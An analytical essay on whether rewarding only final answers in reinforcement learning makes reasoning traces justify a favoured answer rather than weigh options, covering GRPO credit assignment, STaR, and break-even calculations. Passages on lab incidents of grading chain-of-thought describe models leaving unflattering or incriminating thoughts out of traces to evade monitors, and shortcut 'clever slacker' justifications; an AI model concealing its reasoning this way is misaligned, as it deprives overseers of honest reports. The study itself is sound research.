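# Why answer-only rewards may favor justification over evaluation in reasoning traces

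## What does the argument say?

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word and drawing from those probabilities. Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before the final answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). The trace may contain the working for an arithmetic problem, or the considerations on each side when a user asks for advice.

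Much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a program, an answer key or another language model. An answer-only reward, or outcome reward, depends only on the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to train with such a reward, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule checks the answer and the reasoning doesn't affect the score.

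Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and they treat it as a probability distribution over everything it might write, traces and answers together. The reference policy is the same model before this stage of training. It can already write fluent reasoning because it learned from a very large body of human text and usually from worked examples.

The argument is that rewarding a model only for its final answer selects for reasoning traces that justify an answer the model already favored, rather than traces that weigh the options. Opponents reply that the reward favors weighing the options wherever doing so gets more answers right, even if no one reads the trace.

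### One question, two traces

Suppose someone can take a bus that leaves at 8:40 and takes 35 minutes or a train that leaves at 8:55 and takes 15, and they ask a model which will get them into town first. The train arrives at 9:10 and the bus at 9:15, so the train is correct. Suppose also that the model would pick the train four times in five if it had to answer without a reasoning trace. The train is then its already-likely answer, the one it gives the most probability before any reasoning.

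One trace might read: "The train is the better choice. It avoids traffic, and the ride is less than half as long. Leaving a little later is a minor drawback." Another might read: "The bus leaves at 8:40 and takes 35 minutes, so it arrives at 9:15. The train leaves at 8:55 and takes 15 minutes, so it arrives at 9:10. The train arrives first." Both responses end with "the train", which matches the answer key, so both earn the full reward.

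The trace about traffic is a justifying trace, which assembles support for an answer the model already favored. The trace with the two sums is a weighing trace, which compares the options or tests the favored one, so its course could change the answer. If the train left at 9:05, it would arrive at 9:20 and the bus would be the correct answer. The sums would then lead to the bus. The sentences about traffic and short rides would be as easy to write as before, and the justifying trace would still end with the train. On the original question, though, both traces received the same reward.

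A trace's tone doesn't reliably show whether it is weighing or justifying. A trace can list an option's merits as a fair review would and still be justifying, if nothing on the list could have changed the answer. Two short calculations can be a weighing trace if their results could have changed it. Many real traces will mix the two, and an experimenter often has to alter the trace or the question to find out what role the reasoning played.

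### The premises

The argument needs six premises.

1. **The model often favors an answer before it writes.** Without any trace, one answer already has most of the probability.
2. **The reward depends only on the answer.** Two traces that end in the same answer earn the same score, whatever they contain.
3. **Training reinforces the whole trace.** When a response scores above the average for its question, the update strengthens all the words in it, including sentences that did nothing to produce the answer.
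4. **On the training questions, support for the favored answer succeeds at least as often as weighing.** The success rate of a kind of trace is the probability that it ends in the rewarded answer.
5. **The reference policy mostly writes justification, and training stays near it.** People often write to defend a view they already hold, and the model learned from their writing. Developers may also add KL regularization, a penalty on the policy for moving its output distribution away from the reference policy.
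6. **What training reinforces on some questions carries over to others.** A habit acquired on timetables may reappear on medical or moral questions.

Premises 2 and 3 describe the training procedure. The other four are empirical claims, and each could be true for one model and set of questions but false for another.

The two procedural premises are not enough to establish a bias. A reward that treats two traces alike when they reach the same answer favors neither. Training pushes toward justification only if justifying traces reach the rewarded answer more often than weighing traces do. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, and the case against it starts with that premise.

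In the timetable example, the effect of answer-only reward depends on the training questions. If the faster vehicle nearly always arrives first, a trace that argues for the faster vehicle will do about as well as one that calculates the arrival times. It may do better if the model often makes arithmetic mistakes. But if the departure times vary so that the faster vehicle loses half the time, arguing for it gets the reward on only half the questions, while careful calculation gets it on nearly all of them. Answer-only reward would then strongly favor evaluation.

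Premise 4 is therefore most plausible on questions where the model's first guess is usually right. Justifying the first guess reduces accuracy only slightly there, so premise 6 matters a great deal to anyone worried about the result. The harm would come later, on questions where the first guess is wrong and the model justifies it out of habit.

### Increase, persistence and irrelevance

People who discuss this worry often run together three claims that need different premises and different evidence.

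The claim of increase is that training makes justifying traces more common than in the reference policy. It requires a strict form of premise 4, in which justification succeeds more often than weighing on the training questions. An experimenter would test the claim by comparing the share of justifying traces before and after training.

The weaker claim, persistence, is that the reference policy already produces more justification than evaluation, and answer-only training does little to change that. Equal success rates are enough to support this claim, because the reward then favors neither kind of trace and leaves the mix roughly as premise 5 describes it. Finding many one-sided traces in a trained model does not show that training increased them, since the model may have written that way before training and the reward may only have failed to correct it.

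The claim of irrelevance is about trace dependence, which is how much the final answer changes when someone cuts, swaps or alters the trace. It holds that the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains. Yu and colleagues find tasks where cutting the trace short barely changes the model's answer, and they infer that the model had in effect decided before it began to reason. They suggest that on such tasks the trace is an after-the-fact explanation or a by-product of training.

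Irrelevance and justification can each occur without the other. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of choosing the train over the bus before it writes a trace, and a 95 percent chance after it writes three sentences in the train's favor. The trace is one-sided, but it affects the answer, because without it the model would have chosen the bus more often. Yu and colleagues describe a matrix-manipulation task on which accuracy can rise while the traces collapse into vague plans or partial restatements of the instructions. These traces have little effect on the answer, but they hardly argue for it either. A low score for trace dependence is therefore evidence that the trace is irrelevant, but it doesn't show whether training taught the model to justify its answers.

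### Motivated reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, take the term "motivated reasoning" from psychology, where they trace it to Kunda's work of 1990. They define it as reasoning toward a desired outcome, for example by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. They apply the term to a small language model that they rewarded for one kind of behavior and then instructed to do the opposite. The argument does not require the model to want anything, because a high probability on one answer can play the same part as a desired outcome. Premise 1 is only that one answer has a high probability before the trace starts.

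Motivated reasoning is a different fault from unfaithfulness. A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects why the model gave its answer. Howe and Carroll point out that a faithful trace can still mislead its reader if the reasoning itself was motivated.

In the timetable example, suppose the model picks the train because the ride is short, and gives that reason in its trace. The trace is faithful, but the reasoning is bad because it ignores the arrival times. Now suppose the model picks the train because the question mentioned it last, then writes out both sums correctly. This trace is unfaithful, though a reader could learn the right method from it. The argument about answer-only reward predicts one-sided reasoning, and a one-sided trace may or may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

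Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in its April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that it has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reasons. The update cites studies in which models left unflattering information out of their traces. Those omissions show that the traces were unfaithful, but they would support the argument here only alongside evidence that the model favored its answer first and then built a case for it. A model could also mention every influence on its answer and still write one-sided traces.

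### Do graders read the trace in practice?

Premise 2 is that no grader reads the trace and that the score depends only on the answer. Two of the largest laboratories endorse the first condition as policy, but both have accidentally violated it.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend giving automated graders no access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade the people and programs that monitor it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the item as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought"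 and quotes OpenAI's description of safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines therefore describe what developers should do, and are weaker evidence of what happened in any particular training run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026) reports that the company had a policy against grading reasoning traces, but some training runs did so anyway. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4; GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI saw no clear loss in how well monitors could use the traces, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The safety research group Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis. Its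 *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the graders were language models that read transcripts and produced scores that fed into the reward.

Anthropic has a similar policy but has had more accidents. In a December 2025 addition to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) affirmed its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, the company reported two exceptions. Filters with access to traces had screened some of the transcripts used for supervised training, and a technical error had exposed traces to the reward code in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic found the error in graphical computer use, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

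*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further estimates from the company's August 2026 risk report: 5.1 percent of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7 percent for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, and under 0.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz treats these as lower bounds. That seems sensible, because the earlier figure for Mythos Preview was higher and Anthropic admits it has more than once found new leaks after believing it had removed nearly all of them. Even at 8 percent, the trace stayed hidden in more than nine episodes out of ten. By Anthropic's own account, the no-reading condition is a good approximation for the Claude models. OpenAI's summary of its incident gives no comparable percentage.

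Letting graders read the trace and mark down one-sided reasoning may not fix the problem, because a model rewarded for what its trace contains may learn to write whatever the grader likes. OpenAI refuses to grade traces for this reason. In its example, a model that has earned reward for well-behaved traces leaves out the incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. Similarly, if graders rewarded balance, the model could produce balanced-looking traces for answers that were never in doubt.

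The condition that the score depends only on the answer fits practice less well. In their experiment, Howe and Carroll deducted reward when the model failed to put its reasoning and answer between the right tags, so format counted too. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly in environments that give no reward for completing the task and penalize actions such as privilege escalation, in which the model gains access it should not have. The reward in such runs depends on conduct, not on an answer key, so "answer-only" means only that the grader is not supposed to read the trace.

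Rewards on the visible output may also shape the trace indirectly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* offers the guess that Claude models do not sharply separate reasoning from output and sometimes think in the output, where graders can read it. On that view, ordinary training on outputs has done more than the accidental training against the traces to reduce how much reasoning the models put in them. If graders prefer final responses that argue confidently for their conclusions, that habit may likewise spread to the trace, even in a run where no grader had access to it.

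## How does a reward for the answer reach the words before it?

An answer-only reward is one number per response, yet training uses it to adjust hundreds of words. In *STaR*, an early method, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with a filter. They had GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, write a short rationale and an answer for every question in a dataset. They discarded the responses with wrong answers, trained the model on the full text of the rest, and used the trained model to write the next round. They did not check the rationales, but assumed that those ending in the right answer were better than those ending in a wrong one.

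The filter left no training examples for questions the model kept getting wrong, so Zelikman and colleagues added a step they called rationalization. They told the model the correct answer and asked for a rationale leading to it. They then deleted the hint and trained the model on the rationale as if it had reached the answer unaided. One example question in their prompt is where people put grapes just before checking out. The rationale says that the answer should be where groceries go before checkout, and that a grocery cart "makes the most sense". It doesn't discuss alternatives such as the fruit basket or the supermarket.

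STaR still improved accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, it reached 72.5 percent, 12.5 points more than GPT-J trained to answer directly. But Zelikman and colleagues warn that the filter works badly where guessing often succeeds, as in a choice between two options like the bus and the train, because many poor rationales then end in the right answer.

### The policy gradient

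STaR's filter approximates a policy gradient, the method that most reinforcement learning of language models now uses. The model's parameters determine the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters so that the average reward rises fastest:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A\,\nabla\log\pi(w_t\mid q,\,w_{<t})\Big]$$

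Here $J$ is the average reward, $q$ is the question, $w_t$ is the token in position $t$, and $w_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The term $\nabla\log\pi$ is the parameter change that makes that token more likely there. $A$ is the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than the average response to the same question, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the responses the model might write.

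Each token therefore becomes more likely if its response scored above the average and less likely if it scored below. STaR in effect set $A$ to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the model learned only from responses with right answers.

### GRPO on one question

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of this method. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the reward from each point in a response. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with others to the same question.

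Suppose the model writes eight responses to the timetable question, and six correctly answer "the train". The grader gives those six a 1 and the other two a 0, so the mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so a correct response gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about +0.58, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about −1.73. It then applies that number to every token in the response, so in a correct trace the calculation of the 9:10 arrival and a remark about traffic both get +0.58.

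*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. A trained reward model scored the responses, though later work often checks them against an answer key.

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so no trace is favored over another, whether it evaluates or justifies. A model that answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time produces an all-correct group of eight about 66 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy, it does so about 92 percent of the time. GRPO therefore provides a training signal least often on the questions where premise 4 is most plausible.

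Dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the deviation is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages larger. With seven correct out of eight, the one wrong response gets −2.65 on every token, compared with −1.73 for each wrong response when there are two. The reward therefore produces rare but large updates when an answer is nearly certain, and none when it is fully certain.

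### Noise without bias

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that every token in a response has the same advantage if the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted for delay. With no reward along the way, the total still to come is the same from every position, and GRPO computes the group mean only once. They leave out the division by the standard deviation, but that rescales the whole group, so the advantages within a response would still be equal.

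They call this a failure of credit assignment, because when one correct step makes a response succeed, the update reinforces the preamble and filler as strongly as that step. This is true of a single response, but the same filler also appears in responses that fail, where the update weakens it as strongly as everything else. Over many responses, filler is reinforced overall only if it appears in the successful ones more often than chance would predict.

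An identity in their own derivation shows what happens on average. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, whatever the parameters are. If the chance of a correct answer is some constant $c$ regardless of which token $a$ comes next, the expected update from that choice is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=c\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=c\,\nabla 1=0.$$

A phrase that has no effect on the answer therefore has an expected update of zero, but the update from any one group can still make it more or less likely by chance. Suppose the phrase "it avoids traffic" appears in four of the eight responses above and doesn't affect the answer in any of them. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose those four responses, and the net push on the phrase is the sum of their advantages.

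| Responses with the phrase | Ways out of 70 | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 0 wrong | 15 | +2.31 |
| 3 correct, 1 wrong | 40 | 0 |
| 2 correct, 2 wrong | 15 | −2.31 |

The phrase gets a sizable boost in about one group in five, an equally large penalty just as often, and nothing otherwise, so the average is zero. Uniform credit is noisy, but it isn't biased toward text that doesn't affect the answer in the plain gradient, where each update uses fresh responses from the current model.

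In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) call GRPO's baseline biased, by which they mean that the group mean estimates the chance of success from the start of the response and becomes a poor estimate once the model has written half a solution. A poor baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't turn them toward the wrong tokens, provided it doesn't depend on which token the model chose. The group mean breaks that condition slightly because it includes the response's own score, but before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the expected update, by one eighth in a group of eight.

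The noise obscures the effect of text that does a little harm. Suppose the traffic remark lowers the success rate from 76 to 74 percent. Its expected push is then about −0.09 per group, while the random push is typically around 1.5 in either direction. The expected effect would take roughly 250 groups to match the accumulated noise. Uniform credit therefore doesn't remove text that has no effect on the answer, and it is slow to remove text that is slightly harmful.

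Idle text can also become more common because it tends to accompany useful text. If traces that open with the departure times succeed more often and also tend to end with a remark about comfort, reinforcing the opening makes the remark more common too. Even perfect credit assignment wouldn't prevent this, because it would still reinforce the opening.

Premise 3 is accurate as a description of GRPO, then, but it gives justification no advantage, which leaves the matter to premise 4.

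### Harmful text in rewarded traces

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) criticize uniform credit more harshly in *Beyond Uniform Credit*. They took 1,467 responses to grade-school math problems and divided the reasoning into 13,737 short spans. They replaced each span with padding and measured how the probability of the response's final answer changed. The probability fell for most spans, and fell most for chains of calculation. It rose for 481 spans, or 3.5 percent. They call these spans distractors and conclude that standard training "actively reinforces harmful content".

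The counts don't support that conclusion. Khandoga and colleagues report that 76.1 percent of the distractors were in wrong responses, where GRPO penalizes every token. That leaves about 115 in correct responses, or 0.8 percent of all the spans. GRPO can reinforce a distractor in one of those responses, but if distractors lower the chance of success, they would still become less likely on average over training, because the alternatives would succeed more often.

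Khandoga and colleagues also suggest that wordy reasoning is linked with failure, because 76.1 percent of distractors were in wrong responses. But wrong responses contained 83 percent of all spans, so distractors were slightly less common there (3.2 percent of spans) than in correct responses (4.9 percent). The measure also uses whatever answer the response gave, so a distractor in a wrong response is a span that made the wrong answer less likely, which could be a good thing. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rises may come from the method itself, because the model had never seen padding in the middle of a text.

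In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in responses with positive advantages over the first 50 GRPO updates of a small model. They found between 1,942 and 3,119 erroneous tokens at each checkpoint they analyzed. One rewarded response from a larger model answered a geometry problem correctly but also contained broken formulas, stray Korean and the name "Daisy". Every token in it had an advantage of 2.65, the value GRPO gives the only correct response in a group of eight.

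These errors do get positive credit, as Lou and colleagues say. But their figures cover only successful responses, and showing that training strengthens these errors on balance would also require counting the same kinds of error in failed responses. Their other experiment fits the noise explanation better. In an artificial task with known good and bad actions, they compared uniform credit with credit for each step's own reward. Step-level credit always did better, but its lead shrank as the groups grew larger. We would expect this if the problem is mostly noise, because larger groups average out noise but not bias.

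### Where GRPO departs from the plain gradient

The zero-average result applies to the plain gradient. GRPO modifies that gradient in two ways that could matter here.

Clipping limits how far one batch of responses can move a token's probability. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from the same batch, and after the first update the model differs from the one that wrote the responses. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops pushing the new one further once their ratio leaves a set range. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) shows that clipping has no effect while the two models are the same. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect on its training.

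Lou and colleagues made several updates per batch for each of their models and let the ratio range from 0.8 to 1.28. A token with a probability of 1 percent then stops gaining at 1.28 percent, while one at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent. The upper limit restrains only the less likely tokens, which might include the start of a rare sentence such as "But check the bus". This makes training slightly favor wording the model already prefers. The effect is limited because the range resets with each batch, so a rare sentence that keeps leading to rewarded answers can keep gaining.

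The other change concerns length. The original GRPO divides each response's update by its number of tokens. If a correct justifying trace has 100 tokens and a correct weighing trace has 400, each token of the weighing trace gets an update a quarter as large. The same scaling applies to wrong traces, so if both kinds of trace succeed equally often, the effects cancel on average. If weighing succeeds more often, training still moves toward it, but more slowly. In a large group where one trace in ten is a weighing trace, the update toward weighing is about a third of what it would be if all the traces had 100 tokens.

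This calculation assumes that length is unrelated to correctness within each kind of trace. But if weighing traces mostly succeed when they run long, because the extra text is a check that catches a mistake, dividing by length reduces the credit for the successes more than the blame for the short failures. Training can then move away from weighing even though both kinds of trace succeed equally often. If the long weighing traces are mostly failures, the division favors weighing instead.

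Developers can avoid the issue by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives the tokens of long and short correct traces the same push. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning libraries now do this. The formula from He and colleagues still uses the older form.

### Finer-grained credit

Several groups have tried replacing uniform credit with credit for individual tokens. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, blank out one token at a time and measure how much the model's distribution over final answers shifts. They then move credit from tokens with little influence to tokens with more, keeping the total the same. Average scores on five math benchmarks rose from 51.3 with GRPO to 53.7 for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 57.3 to 59.5 for another, while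 random weights didn't help. Khandoga and colleagues weighted spans by their masking measure and gained 0.8 to 1.1 points on grade-school math, though only one of the three final gains was statistically significant. They found no gain on code.

He and colleagues had the model re-score its own traces after telling it that the solution was excellent or terrible. The tokens whose probability changed most were often connecting words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But". Cutting the credit on these sensitive tokens by at most 20 percent raised the average score on five benchmarks from 49.0 to 53.7 for the smaller of two models, and from 71.2 to 73.3 for the larger. But mildly increasing their credit also beat GRPO, and strong cuts made training collapse, which makes it hard to conclude that the words were getting too much credit to begin with.

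These gains suggest that uniform credit wastes some of the training signal. But the experiments measured accuracy, and finer credit might not make traces less one-sided. Li's and Khandoga's methods both reward influence on the answer the trace gave. In a justifying trace, the sentence "The train is the better choice" probably has a lot of influence. A check of the bus times that merely confirms the train may have very little. Khandoga and colleagues concede that their measure can miss error checking. When the first guess is right, such a scheme could strengthen the assertion more than the check.

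## When does a justifying trace earn more than a weighing one?

GRPO scores each response against other responses to the same question, so a kind of trace becomes more common on that question if it reaches the rewarded answer more often than the alternatives do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof of this as a defense of RLVR, but the same proof can count against RLVR if the traces are labeled differently.

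### The theorem

Wen and colleagues divide responses by whether the reasoning is correct, meaning logically accurate and complete. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the reasoning.

The theorem assumes "logical coherence", meaning that correct reasoning reaches the right answer with a higher probability ($\alpha$) than incorrect reasoning does ($\beta$). It also assumes that the group of responses contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable.

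If a share $p$ of the responses reason correctly, the average reward is

$$\mu=p\alpha+(1-p)\beta.$$

A response with correct reasoning has an expected reward of $\alpha$. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, its expected advantage is

$$\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

For a response with incorrect reasoning it is

$$\frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

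Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, correct reasoning has a positive expected advantage and incorrect reasoning has a negative one. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common on that question, even though no grader checks the reasoning.

### Changing the labels

The proof works for any division of traces into two kinds with different success rates, because it never uses the meaning of "correct". Wen and colleagues themselves replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with RLVR, grew longer during training.

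Now let $p$ be the share of weighing traces, and let $q_W$ and $q_J$ be the success rates of weighing and justifying traces. The expected advantage of a weighing trace is

$$\frac{(1-p)(q_W-q_J)}{\sigma}.$$

People on both sides of the argument can accept this formula, because their disagreement is about the sign of $q_W-q_J$.

Logical coherence is easy to accept for the original labels, since a complete and accurate argument rarely ends in a wrong answer. It is harder to accept for the new labels, because a model can compare both arrival times and get one wrong, while a one-sided case for the train may contain no false statements and end in the right answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail even for correct reasoning, when a bias from earlier training happens to produce the right answer, and that GRPO may then reinforce the bias.

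The two success rates can also be equal. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes the "clever slacker" problem, in which a model gets its answer through a shortcut and then makes up a plausible but faulty justification. If the shortcut is as accurate as proper reasoning, both strategies are optimal under answer-only reward. This tie could explain why justifying traces persist during training, but not why they would become more common. Xu also points out that a small extra reward term, such as a format bonus or a length penalty, can decide between tied strategies.

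### Measuring the gap

No one has measured $q_W$ and $q_J$ directly, but two studies come close. *FAPO (2025)* finds that 20 to 40 percent of correct responses from several models contain flawed reasoning. In a simulation of learning that used accuracy on each sample as a proxy for the stage of training, this share stayed near 30 percent as accuracy rose.

Suppose that share is exactly 30 percent and that every wrong response also contains a flaw. Flawed reasoning would then reach the correct answer about 23 percent of the time on questions the model answers correctly half the time, and about 73 percent of the time on questions it answers correctly 90 percent of the time. Sound reasoning always succeeds under these assumptions, so its advantage is much smaller on easy questions. Premise 4 predicts a similar pattern for justifying traces, though flawed reasoning isn't the same as justification.

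Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared right and wrong responses to the same question. They used Qwen3-8B, which writes a long trace before answering in THINK mode and skips that trace in NO-THINK mode, though it can still show some working. They sampled 20 NO-THINK responses to each of 256 math questions and put them in groups of five. They then used the original model to score the responses, counting a response as more THINK-like the more probable its words became when the model read them in THINK mode.

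Within groups that had the same number of right answers, the right responses were more THINK-like than the wrong ones by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points. The difference was largest in groups where only one response in five was right. A single GRPO update computed from these responses moved the model's internal activations slightly toward THINK mode. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the advantages within each group, the activations moved slightly the other way.

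Traces in THINK mode contain many more phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which suggest weighing, although a model can write "wait" and go on defending the same answer. The result therefore suggests $q_W$ is above $q_J$ for this model on these math questions, but probably not by much at the start of training.

### Why arguing for a favorite can help

A one-sided trace can improve accuracy because a model draws its answer at random from its probabilities. In the timetable example, the model outputs "the bus" one time in five if it answers immediately. Suppose that after three sentences in the train's favor, it outputs "the bus" only one time in fifty.

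Those sentences raise the success rate from 80 to 98 percent if the train is correct and lower it from 20 to 2 percent if the bus is. The gain and the loss are both 18 points, so arguing for the favored answer beats answering immediately whenever that answer is right on more than half of the questions. The trace can help without discovering anything, because it reduces the sampling noise around a first impression that is usually right.

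Some training methods reward this effect directly. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 math problems without an answer key, rewarding responses that matched the most common answer among the model's own samples. Early in training, the model matched or beat one trained with the correct answers on three benchmarks. Its accuracy later collapsed while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports the same rise and fall, and finds that training stayed stable when the experimenters masked the wrong majority answers.

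He, Zuo and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether that preference was right or wrong. In a related test, they trained it separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. This gives some support to premise 6, because a habit of strengthening first impressions carried over to other questions, but two test problems are very few.

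These experiments show that a model can become more accurate by settling on the answers it already tends to give. They don't show that training with an answer key works the same way, because that training doesn't reward a favored answer when it is wrong. In these experiments, the most common answer is the one the model reaches most often after writing a trace, which may differ from the answer it favored before writing.

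### A break-even point

If justifying helps when the favored answer is right and hurts when it is wrong, the overall result depends on how often it is right. Consider a made-up model with these success rates:

| Favored answer | Justifying trace | Weighing trace | Better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 98% | 85% | Justifying, 13 points |
| Wrong | 2% | 50% | Weighing, 48 points |

Weighing corrects the model's answer on half of the questions where its first impression is wrong. It also replaces some right answers with wrong ones, because the model makes mistakes when it compares the options.

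Let $c$ be the share of questions on which the favored answer is right, and suppose the model uses the same mix of traces on every question. Justifying and weighing then break even when

$$0.13\,c=0.48\,(1-c),\qquad c=\frac{0.48}{0.61}\approx 0.79.$$

If the favored answer is right on 90 percent of the questions, justifying leads to the right answer on 88.4 percent and weighing on 81.5 percent. If it is right on 60 percent, justifying leads to the right answer on 59.6 percent and weighing on 71 percent. The same model would learn to justify from the first set of questions and to weigh from the second.

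### What the standard deviation does

That calculation weights all questions equally. GRPO does not, because it divides by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ for rewards of 0 and 1.

Suppose the two kinds of trace are equally common. Where the favored answer is right, the average success rate is 91.5 percent and the standard deviation is 0.28. Where it is wrong, the average is 26 percent and the standard deviation is 0.44. Dividing by the smaller number gives more weight to the questions on which justifying wins. The break-even condition becomes

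$$\frac{0.13}{0.28}\,c=\frac{0.48}{0.44}\,(1-c),$$

and $c$ falls to about 0.70.

When $c$ is between 0.70 and 0.79, GRPO can therefore push toward the less accurate kind of trace. At $c=0.75$, weighing gets 76 percent of the questions right and justifying gets 74 percent, but dividing by the standard deviation makes justifying earn more. Weighing wouldn't disappear completely, because as it becomes rare, the two standard deviations converge and the threshold rises back toward 0.79. At $c=0.75$, the mix would settle at about 4 percent weighing traces.

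These figures assume large groups. With groups of eight, about half of those on the easier questions contain only right answers and so have no effect on training. This cancels much of the extra weight and puts the threshold at about 0.76. The division helps justification in this example, but by no more than nine points. Versions of GRPO that leave it out keep the threshold at 0.79.

### When the model knows it is unsure

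The break-even calculation assumes that the model can't choose when to weigh, but the reward doesn't require this. If a model can distinguish two sets of questions, it can learn to weigh answers in one set and justify an answer in the other.

Suppose a model is confident on 80 percent of questions, where its favored answer is right 95 percent of the time, and unsure on the rest, where it is right 45 percent of the time. The favored answer is then right on 85 percent of questions overall. If the model has to use the same kind of trace on every question, justifying does better than weighing and gets 83.6 percent right. But the favored answer's accuracy is above the threshold only on the confident questions, and it is well below the threshold on the unsure ones. A model that justifies when confident and weighs when unsure gets 87.7 percent right, so answer-only reward favors that policy over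 constant justification.

I think this is the best reply to the averaging argument, because a high $c$ across the training set no longer shows that training suppresses weighing. The reply still leaves a problem with the 4 percent of all questions on which the model is confident and wrong, because there it argues for the wrong answer. Weighing would correct its answer on about half of these, but the model has no way to separate them from the much larger number on which it is confident and right, and weighing would lose 13 points on each of those.

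*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason (2026)* reviews several systems that adjust their reasoning to the question, which bears on whether models can learn this kind of selective weighing. AdaptThink, for example, uses a question's difficulty to choose between thinking and answering directly, while ARM chooses among formats that include a direct answer, a short trace and a long one. The review concludes that models can learn such choices and that the results can be better than those from always writing a long trace. It also cautions that most of the tests used mathematics, so it is unclear whether the choices would match difficulty in other subjects.

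This evidence about answer-only rewards is weaker than it looks, because the training often uses other signals too. *When2Think (2026)* uses stored estimates of each question's difficulty and adds an efficiency bonus to the reward for a right answer. These systems also choose whether or how much to reason, but a long trace can still be one-sided.

### Success rates for single steps

So far the comparison has been between whole traces. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, make the same comparison for each step. They model reasoning as a series of choices among fixed operations, such as adding one pair of digits in a long sum. Their task-advantage ratio for an operation at a given step is

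$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{the model chooses it})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{the model does not})}.$$

They prove that the expected update makes the operation more likely if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If a trace contained only one choice, between weighing and justifying, the ratio for weighing would be $q_W/q_J$.

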